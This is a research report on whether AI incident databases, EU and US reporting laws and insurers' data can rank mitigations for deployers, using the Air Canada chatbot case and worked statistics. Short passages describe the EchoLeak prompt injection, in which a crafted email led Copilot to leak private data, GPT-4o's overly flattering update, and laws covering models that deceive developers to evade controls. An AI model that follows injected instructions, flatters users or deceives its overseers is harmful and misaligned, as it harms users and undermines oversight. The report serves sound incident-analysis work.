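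GMF also doesn't suit incidents in which the technology worked as intended, such as a convincing deepfake. Such incidents are a large part of the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents.

The MIT causal taxonomy can classify any incident, but its categories are too broad to help anyone choose a remedy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* tagged 51% of incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before deployment. A deployer who learns that an AI caused harm unintentionally after deployment still doesn't know whether better testing, a narrower task or human review would have helped.

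The tracker also includes more specific explanations of each incident. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), a language model diagrammed potential causes and listed ambiguities in the reports. Both could help an analyst decide what to investigate, but the proposed causes are guesses based mostly on news coverage, and the model can't find a cause that no reporter knew about.

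### How well do coders agree?

The CSET team found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives no figure for how much disagreement remained.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) does give figures, from a small pilot study. Two reviewers independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. The researchers measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa:

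Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-step gap on the scale counts nine times as much as a one-step gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They agreed more when assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI law, with a kappa of 0.56.

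Poor agreement on severity is a serious problem for ranking mitigations, because a deployer needs to know whether a mitigation prevents large harms or small ones. Some of the disagreement may arise because reports often leave out how badly people were hurt, and more training for reviewers would not fix that.

The researchers then compared labels from eight language models with those the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications.

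That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the researchers measured how often the reviewers agreed with each other but how often the models matched the final labels. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four through discussion, choosing each reviewer's label twice. Each reviewer then matches the final labels on eight incidents. A model that matches seven would beat the "human level" of six but still be less accurate than either reviewer.

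The researchers also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents they used to test them, so the results may be worse on new incidents. They plan a larger study that holds some incidents back for testing. Until then, the tracker's labels seem good enough for finding cases to read, but too uncertain to justify small differences in a ranking.

Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in the agent registry, but that person could see the first curator's labels. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label.

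### What is missing for a ranking

The public databases differ in what they record about each incident:

| Source | Deployer | Mitigations in place | Whether they failed | Users exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as alleged | No field | No field | No field | For some incidents, through GMF |
| OECD monitor | Only if the summary names it | No field, but it has a level of autonomy | No field | No field | No field |
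| AIAAIC | Yes | No field | No field | No field | Broad categories |
| MIT tracker | Yes, from AIID | No field | No field | No field | Suggested by a language model |
| Agent Incident Registry | Partly, through the vendor and target | Yes, if the source mentions them | Yes, but unknown in 80% of records | No field | Yes, as the mechanism of the failure or attack |

AIID's deployer column is of limited use for ranking mitigations because it names whoever operated the system. In a voice-cloning scam, that is the scammer, who has no interest in mitigations. Of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026, Atherton lists 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 12 under sexual imagery and 12 under other misuse of synthetic media or people's identities, which together make up about half of the total. A ranking for organisations like Air Canada would first have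 to exclude most of these incidents.

The OECD's autonomy level is the closest field to a record of human review in the large databases. Its categories include "human-in-the-loop", in which a person takes part in each decision, and "human-out-of-the-loop". But the language model assigns a level even when the article describes no particular system. It labeled an Indian central banker's speech warning about AI in finance "human-out-of-the-loop", so an analyst who treated this field as a record of safeguards would count the speech as an unsupervised deployment.

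Finding comparable incidents is more promising. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method from Trustible, a company that sponsors AIID, for finding incidents that involve systems with a similar purpose to the deployer's own. A language model writes a short statement of each system's purpose, and software searches for similar ones. This works better than searching by model, because a popular model has many unrelated uses and different models can fail at the same task. An airline could use the method to find customer-service failures at other companies, but not chatbots that had worked without trouble.

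### Which failures get into the records

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an incident must meet to reach a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition of an incident.

Differences at each filter multiply into a large bias. Suppose one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 30% chance. About 26% of the first kind would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the second. If both happened equally often, the database would contain about 360 times as many of the first kind.

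If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, the answer is likely to be recorded in an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one rejection, so perhaps nobody notices the pattern before the lender replaces the model. A ranking based on recorded incidents would therefore make mitigations against embarrassing chatbot answers seem more valuable than checks for unfair lending, even if unfair lending did more harm.

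Researchers' interests also affect what gets recorded. In the Agent Incident Registry, one security research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. None of those 75 involved actual harm, and leaving them out raises the share of records with harm from 24% to 31%.

Editors can fill some gaps by searching for neglected events. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from that small country. The search made the database more complete, but it also made AI harm look more common in Kosovo than in countries nobody has searched as carefully.

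### What a rising count can show

AIID is growing faster than it was a year ago. Atherton's 2025 roundup covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October, and the February 2026 roundup covers 108 for November to January. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July.

The Kosovo search explains part of the last jump. The editors also added many older events, including a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023. Only 28 of the first 100 incidents in the batch have a recorded date between May and July 2026. The jump therefore doesn't show that AI became 36% more harmful in the summer of 2026. Measuring a trend requires at least counting incidents by when they happened, although recent periods will then look safer than they were until the editors catch up.

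Shares can also mislead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents that came from AI systems lacking capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If such failures rose from 50 out of 100 incidents to 75 out of 300, their share would halve even though their number grew. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could be because journalists are writing more about AI companies and products.

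A rising count shows that certain harms have occurred, and new types of entry can warn deployers about failures they hadn't considered. To find out whether a harm is becoming more common per use, an analyst also needs to estimate how much the systems are used. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that specifies a subject, an opportunity, a risk event and a timeframe, which they call SORT. For the Air Canada case, the question could be in how many conversations per year an airline's chatbot gives a wrong rule to customers who ask about refunds.

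The analyst then estimates both the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities for harm in two periods. The result falls into one of four main categories:

| | Less harm per use | More harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Less use | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data are too poor to tell, the trend is "unclassifiable".

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%.

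The fall depends almost entirely on figures from OpenAI, which had published how often successive models gave undesirable answers in "challenging" conversations about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all conversations about self-harm with every company's chatbots. Ordinary conversations may go wrong less often than challenging ones, and other companies' models may not have improved as much. The incident databases hardly affected the result because they contain only a few of the estimated millions of cases.

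Even if the improvement is real, the "mitigating" label doesn't identify which mitigation caused it. OpenAI changed its models during 2025, but users and their questions may have changed too.

The method works less well for deliberate attacks, because criminals don't publish how often they try and fail. When Mengesha and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't classify either one.

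## Can reporting laws and insurers supply the missing data?

Journalists can rarely find out which safeguards a company had in place before its AI system failed. Governments can order companies to disclose this, and insurers can ask about it before they sell a policy. But the main reporting laws put most of the duty on developers and cover mostly serious harm, so they will probably contribute little to a shortlist of mitigations for deployers. Insurers could contribute more, because they also know which of their customers had no incident.

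### Who has to report, and when

The table below draws on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) and Sidhu and colleagues.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, usually the developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure and for breaches across several countries, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
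| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | The same harms, plus serious cyber security breaches, such as theft of a model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

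New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident. Neither state's law would make an airline report what its chatbot told a customer. According to Wei and Heim, China has required companies to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023, but that rule covers content rather than harm.

### Europe's rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that applies widely to ordinary businesses. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A chatbot that answers questions about airfares doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories, so a European version of the Moffatt case would probably produce no report.

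Deployers have a smaller duty. If they identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider within 24 hours, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They take over the provider's duties only if they can't reach the provider. So the provider usually writes the report, and it may not know whether the deployer had anyone checking the system's output.

The draft guidance narrows the duty further. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and large-scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Incidents that result from users' unexpected errors don't count. This last exclusion is the biggest problem for a deployer shortlist, because staff training is supposed to prevent such errors. An analyst who relied on these reports would see few cases that training could have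 prevented and might rank training too low.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves many incidents to other laws. For medical devices, critical infrastructure and many financial firms, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and it doesn't apply to cars or aircraft. One of the European Commission's examples of indirect harm is an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. If that system is a medical device, the patient's injury falls under the medical device rules instead. A complete dataset would have to combine the records of several regulators.

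### What the form leaves out

The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), covers what went wrong, the effects, the likely cause, the number of users affected and the actions taken afterwards. The final report must also describe possible root causes. The form has no field for the mitigations that were in place before the incident.

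A provider could mention its safeguards in the free-text description, but an analyst couldn't distinguish "no safeguard" from "not mentioned". Suppose 40 of 100 reports mention human review, and a survey shows that 60% of all deployments have it. If the deployments in the other 60 reports had no review, the risk ratio is (40/60) ÷ (60/40) = 0.44, and review seems to reduce risk. If 40 of those 60 had review that the provider didn't mention, the ratio is (80/20) ÷ (60/40) = 2.67, and review seems to increase risk. One compulsory yes-or-no question about human review would show which figure is right.

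The form does have a field for the system's registration number in an EU database. An analyst could use that number to look for registered systems with no reported incidents, which would serve as a comparison group. This wouldn't provide a similar group of deployers, because thousands of organisations may use the same system.

The duty to investigate may prove more useful than the reporting form. Providers must investigate every serious incident, and until they have informed the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives configuration changes and edited log files as examples of such changes. An investigator could therefore still find out which safeguards were on at the time of the incident.

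National regulators receive the reports and must notify the Commission of every serious incident. For some systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models, the reports go instead to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the relevant information to a national regulator. The draft guidance doesn't provide for publishing the reports, so outside researchers may never see them.

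### Why few reports will arrive before 2028

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers very little for now because the European Union has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. They also postponed the deployer's duty to alert the provider.

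Administrative preparations aren't complete either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission still hadn't published the final guidance in late July 2026. The Commission's list of national contact points included only eight countries, three of them provisionally.

Even after 2027, the rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. Early reports will therefore come mostly from new systems, so comparing them with a survey of all systems could be misleading.

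Suppose 20% of 1,000 old systems and 80% of 1,000 new ones have a safeguard that halves the yearly risk of an incident from 10% to 5%. Only the new systems report incidents, so the data contain 40 incidents with the safeguard and 20 without it. A survey of all 2,000 systems would find the safeguard in half of them, giving a risk ratio of (40/20) ÷ (50/50) = 2, so the safeguard would seem to double the risk. If the survey covers only new systems, the ratio is (40/20) ÷ (80/20) = 0.5, which is correct.

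### The form for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a reporting duty since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They can comply by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

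The information required here comes closer to what a ranking needs. According to act legal, the root cause analysis must cover "any failures or circumventions" of the developer's mitigations. Developers must also report related patterns from their monitoring, which can include data on near misses. They can omit both from the initial report but must include them in the final one, due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

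Under the code, developers must also keep a detailed description of each model's safety mitigations for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore compare the mitigations of models that had serious incidents with those of models that didn't.

The small number of developers limits what incident data can show. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers. Suppose five of 11 developers use a mitigation, and three of the 11 have a serious incident in a year. If the mitigation did nothing, there would still be a 12% chance that all three were among the six developers without it.

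The incidents may also be hard to count. The code allows developers to include several similar incidents in the report on the first one, so an analyst could count them as one. Unresolved incidents need an update at least every four weeks, but act legal points out that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An analyst could therefore count one incident several times. The draft form for high-risk systems does have such a field.

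Deployers also couldn't adopt most of these mitigations. An airline can't retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests, though it could choose a supplier with a better record. Deployers may still contribute some information, because the code requires developers to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

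### What a high threshold hides

An earlier version of New York's law would have covered only events tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A threshold that high might yield no cases for years. The regulator would learn a lot from a single case, but one case isn't enough to rank mitigations.

Lower thresholds can also leave too few cases. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 chatbot deployments have 100 incidents a year. If one incident in 50 is serious enough to report, the regulator receives two reports a year. After five years it has ten, still too few to show whether review protects or harms. Reaching 100 reports would take 50 years, and the chatbots would have changed completely by then.

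Near misses also matter because they are evidence of a mitigation working. Suppose reviewers catch 900 wrong answers in a year and miss 100, which reach customers. Review then has a 90% success rate, which can be calculated without a comparison group. If the law covers only serious harm, and two of the 100 missed answers cause it, the regulator receives two reports, both from deployments where review failed.

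The 90% figure depends on an accurate count of missed errors. If customers don't notice half of the wrong answers they receive, reviewers missed 200, and the success rate is 82%. A deployer could check the count by having a second reviewer read a random sample of the answers that the first one approved.

Most of these legal definitions leave out near misses. California's is a partial exception because it can cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even before anyone is harmed. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must materially increase catastrophic risk.

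### Two more detailed proposals

The OECD has published 29 criteria for incident reports, and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, has proposed components for a compulsory scheme. Sidhu and colleagues compare both with the Commission's approach.

The OECD's criteria cover causes in more detail than the EU form for high-risk systems does. They separate direct causes from contributing factors and include categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Overreliance is a particularly useful category for deployers. If many incidents happened because employees trusted the AI too much, adding an employee to approve its answers may not help much. But the cause alone doesn't show which mitigations the deployer already had.

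CSET's proposal includes more technical documentation and more questions about the harm, such as whether anyone can remedy it. It also seems to come closer to covering safeguards, since Sidhu and colleagues cite it when they recommend linking system logs to an organisation's records of its existing safeguards and policies. Those records would show what a deployer had documented, but none of the questions that Sidhu and colleagues describe from either proposal is about whether each safeguard worked.

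A form could cover this by asking, for each common safeguard, whether the deployer had it, whether it operated during the incident, and whether it prevented or reduced the harm. For the policy link in the Air Canada chatbot's reply, the answers would be yes, yes and no. Those answers would distinguish this case from one in which the link was missing or broken. An analyst needs that distinction to judge whether the safeguard itself is weak or the deployer implemented it badly.

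### Should companies report everything?

Two CSET researchers, Dixon and Frase, argue for compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. This would capture small harms, such as unfair credit scores, that can add up even if no single case meets a threshold for serious harm.

Reports from many kinds of people also make incident data more complete. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7%. A similar estimate for AI incidents would help analysts correct their counts for underreporting.

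A reporting law that covers only what a developer's own monitoring detects would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues on cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

A regulator could require full reports on serious incidents and a one-page form for a random sample of minor ones, say one in every 100. Reporting every minor incident would add work for the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out information that requires no action, which makes sense for a regulator that must respond to each report within seven days. Nobody needs to respond to each case to produce a ranking, so a sample would be enough.

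Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting chat logs than to collecting facts about safeguards. Logs can reveal who a user is even after a company removes the names, whereas a statement that a human reviewed the answer reveals almost nothing about the user. Companies may also worry that describing their defences would help attackers or competitors. The EU's code deals with this by letting developers remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish, while the AI Office can see the full version.

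Liability is a harder problem. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. The Commission wants Article 73 to serve both purposes. The Commission's draft reporting form includes a disclaimer that a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident, but the law firm act legal doubts that a similar assurance for general-purpose models will necessarily hold in practice.

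Fear of lawsuits already keeps many findings about cyber intrusions from being written down, and it would probably also discourage answers to a question about missing safeguards. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. American aviation offers a model for the learning system, in which pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator that could penalise them. A similar body for AI could collect deployers' reports on safeguards and near misses while regulators continued to investigate serious harm.

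### What an insurer would need

An insurer that covers AI losses could rank mitigations much as Marsh McLennan ranked cyber controls. It would need to ask every applicant the same questions about safeguards before the policy starts, and to record which claims involved an AI system.

It would also need many customers. A standard formula gives the number of policyholders required in each group, with and without a mitigation, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level:

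n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly claim rate without the mitigation and p₂ is the rate with it. If human review halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer needs about 4,700 policyholders in each group for a year. The two groups together would make about 70 claims. If review cuts the rate by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, the insurer needs about 35,000 policyholders in each group. At-Bay analyzed more than 100,000 policy years, so a cyber insurer can reach that scale, but a new AI insurance product might take many years to do so.

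Insurers could start collecting data before such a product grows. A company that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive may claim under a policy that covers fraud, and the insurer could add a question about AI to its existing claim form. The answers would be less reliable than they look, because a victim may not know whether a scammer used AI. An insurer whose policies exclude AI losses would learn much less.

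Claims would also miss most small failures. An insurer with a deductible as low as $1,000 would never receive a claim for the $812.02 that Air Canada had to pay. Insurers' data could therefore help rank mitigations against expensive failures, but a deployer worried about frequent wrong answers would learn more from its own records.

AI claims may also arrive in clusters because many companies use the same model. Suppose a faulty update makes 200 companies' chatbots invent refund rules in the same week. The resulting claims would be close to a single event for an insurer estimating yearly risk, but they would be unusually informative for comparing mitigations. If 100 of the companies had human review and five of them made a claim, compared with 20 of the 100 without review, the risk ratio would be 0.25 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.64). Differences between models couldn't explain the gap, because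 all 200 companies had the same fault at the same time, but the companies with review might also have been more careful in other ways.

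## What do current lists of AI mitigations rest on, and what have incidents added?

Current lists of AI mitigations rest mostly on expert recommendations. Researchers have begun to study thousands of incident reports, but the reports mainly describe what companies, courts and regulators did afterwards. To learn what would have prevented an incident, analysts still have to examine cases one at a time.

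### What 831 recommendations show

For the MIT scan, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted the mitigations into 23 types. Testing and auditing was the largest type, with 127 entries, ahead of risk management with 125 and data governance with 57. Staged deployment, releasing a system to a few users before everyone gets it, had only 8.

These totals depend heavily on how detailed each document is. A profile for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, supplied 203 of the mitigations and a British government guide supplied 170, so these two documents account for 45% of the list. If we instead count how many documents mention each type, data governance falls from third place to joint 12th.

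A high count doesn't show that a measure works. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency may not reflect importance or adoption, and they didn't evaluate effectiveness or cost. Experts also may not mean the same thing by a popular term. All 13 documents recommend some form of risk management. But when Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI experts about 50 safety practices in 2023, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

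The list is also hard for a deployer to use. Many entries don't name the risk they address, so an airline worried about false answers can't simply pick out the measures against them. Most of the documents are about organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced models. In an earlier account of the scan, Saeri and colleagues wrote that they didn't understand what other groups, including large companies that buy AI, could do.

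### What 76 experts thought would work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how effective mitigations are. They invited 303 people who work on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 answered.

The experts considered 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures did well in both the ratings and the selections. The last column below gives the closest measure an airline could take, which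 the experts did not rate.

| Measure for developers | Experts who agreed, across the four risks | Nearest equivalent for an airline's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Tell the supplier about wrong answers and near misses |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Test the chatbot on refund questions before launch |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Protect staff who report problems |
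| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% | Have an outsider review the airline's tests |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Hire an outsider to test the chatbot |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% | Make one executive responsible for the chatbot |
| Fixed limits that halt development or release | 51–78% | Decide in advance which error rate would take the chatbot offline |
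| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Block refund answers that contradict the policy page |

The percentages show how many experts expect a measure to help, not how much. If 90% think one measure would cut a risk slightly and 60% think another would nearly eliminate it, the weaker measure gets the higher score. Even with a random sample, 76 answers would give a figure of 70% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between measures mean little.

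Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions were reasonable for a survey meant to inform European rules, but a deployer can't rely on any of them. In cyber security, how well an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Several of the experts similarly commented that a risk assessment depends heavily on who carries it out and how independent they are. Only about six of the 76 worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical difficulties.

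The survey results don't apply directly to deployers, because the experts were judging different harms. Most of them thought that assessing a model before release would reduce the risk of attacks on infrastructure or of the model helping with biological weapons. Testing a chatbot before launch may also keep it from stating the wrong refund rules, but the survey provides no evidence for that.

The survey by Uuk and colleagues and the MIT scan also overlap too much to confirm each other. For 21 of the 27 measures, the survey cites the British government guide or the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. The 13 documents in the MIT scan include both of these and the paper by Uuk and colleagues. The agreement between the survey and the scan on testing before release therefore partly reflects the same advice.

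### What happened after the incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska et al.) draws on 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read every article and listed any actions reported as taken after the incident. The model found no such action or no AI incident for 2,803 entries.

The researchers then compared these actions with the MIT taxonomy. They kept its 23 types and added nine, including court action, compensation, restrictions on the system, and denial. The model assigned each entry up to five of the 32 types. A formatting error removed nine entries, leaving 6,893. Some of these entries describe the same incident, because a case can appear in more than one database.

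Investigation was the most common response in all three databases:

| Reported response | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 43% | 33% | 30% |
| Reporting the incident | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Action by courts or law enforcement | 22% | 22% | 24% |

Restrictions on an AI system, such as switching off a feature, appeared in 20% to 25% of entries, depending on the database. Compensation and other financial or market measures appeared in 13% to 16%, and denial in 3% to 4%. In each database, more than three-quarters of entries included at least one of the nine added types.

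The incidents added many responses that the recommended lists had left out, but some of these, such as lawsuits and regulators' orders, aren't safeguards a deployer can adopt. The percentages also depend on what journalists can see. Court rulings are public, but a company may fix its chatbot without telling anyone, so Popchanovska and colleagues expect the percentages to overstate legal and financial responses and understate internal engineering work.

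### How accurate are the labels?

To check the first step, the researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare the output for 100 articles with the originals. It rated 325 of 375 extracted statements (87%) as faithful. Most of the errors dropped a qualification, such as "reportedly", and many involved articles in languages other than English. The first model had found no action in 26 of the articles, and the check confirmed all 26. The check didn't measure how many actions the first model missed in the other articles.

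For the labels, two people independently classified 300 entries without seeing the model's choices. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both sides chose by the number that at least one side chose:

| Comparison | Labels in common | Labels chosen by at least one | Jaccard index | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 931 | 1,417 | 0.66 | 27% |
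| Model and person 1 | 941 | 1,242 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Model and person 2 | 1,059 | 1,306 | 0.81 | 55% |

The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. This is a fairer test than the MIT pilot on severity, because the researchers compared the model and the annotators in the same way. But the model and the annotators saw only the names of the labels, not their definitions. High agreement shows that they interpreted the names similarly, but they could all have misunderstood a category in the same way.

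Some entries are clearly mislabeled. In one, a company executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you", and the model classified this as denial. Another entry, about ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, is labeled as restricting an AI system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different tool. Such mistakes matter little in a count of thousands of entries, but they matter more to an analyst choosing mitigations for one kind of failure, who may have only a few dozen entries to use.

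### Why a response is not a safeguard

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported response isn't necessarily an effective one. Their data don't even show that anyone carried it out, because an article may report only a promise. After the Moffatt case, for example, Air Canada said it would update its chatbot, but the entries don't show whether it did.

Responses also often address a different problem from the one that caused the harm. The study describes cases in New York, Utah and California in which lawyers filed documents citing fake court decisions generated by AI. The New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, two firms in the California case had to pay $31,000, and a firm in Utah dismissed the law clerk who had prepared the filing. Looking up each decision before filing would have prevented all of these incidents. An analyst who counted only the responses would find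 court sanctions in every case and might never list that check as a mitigation.

A company's response to an incident can suggest which safeguards it lacked. If 30 of 100 companies add human review after an incident, some of them probably lacked it before. Others may have had a weak version or may have wanted to look responsible. Adding review afterward also doesn't show that it would have stopped the incident.

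The technology news site CNET is a more informative case. It published AI-written articles with factual errors and eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories. It told readers that a human editor checked the articles before publication. If an editor did check the faulty articles, this is a rare public record of a safeguard that was in place and failed.

The study wasn't designed to collect such facts. An early version of the model's instructions also picked up preventive measures, but the researchers excluded them because they wanted only responses. Someone building a shortlist for deployers could instead use a model to extract the safeguards that each article reports were in place before the incident. Most articles would probably mention none, but even a few hundred that did would be more useful than thousands that report lawsuits.

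### Finding the cause of one failure

News reports rarely contain enough detail to explain a failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigators who can see a system's records. It distinguishes three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** are part of the agent wherever it runs, such as its training, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools.
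- **Contextual factors** belong to the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors usually lead to the cognitive error, which is the last step before the harm. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the orders and gives generic advice instead. Retraining the model wouldn't solve this problem, but the company could raise the limit or have the agent tell customers that it can't see their orders.

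Each kind of cause requires different records, and a deployer can often do something about it even without access to the model:

| Cause | Records that help to identify it | What a deployer could change |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting software, lists of changes | Correct the instructions, add a filter, or change supplier |
| Contextual factor | User requests, web pages and files the agent read, tool errors | Repair the tool, or limit what the agent can reach |
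| Cognitive error | The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions | Narrow the task, or require approval for risky actions |

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker could place text in an inbox that the assistant read, and the connecting software failed to block either the malicious instructions or the leak. It is unclear whether the assistant mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To investigate that, Microsoft would need the assistant's written reasoning, which doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. In either case, a company using Copilot could reduce the damage by limiting which files the assistant can open.

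Even complete records may not be enough to identify the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had full access to the model, but it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

Deployers need to keep records long enough for investigators to use them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some business customers could arrange for no storage at all. The tribunal in the Moffatt case, however, ruled more than a year after the chatbot conversation. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing full logs for an initial period and extending that period when someone reports an incident. Where mistakes could be serious, such as in financial advice, they recommend a longer initial period. To protect privacy,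 they suggest putting only redacted extracts in incident reports and letting investigators request the rest.

The framework produces explanations to test but doesn't rank mitigations. To rank them with it, analysts would have to apply it consistently to many incidents, but public databases don't contain the necessary logs.

Other researchers have tried to infer causes from public reports alone. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) used expert judgement to identify likely technical causes of incidents in AIID, and this approach became AIID's GMF taxonomy. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed having language models suggest possible causes, partly to help prioritise mitigations.

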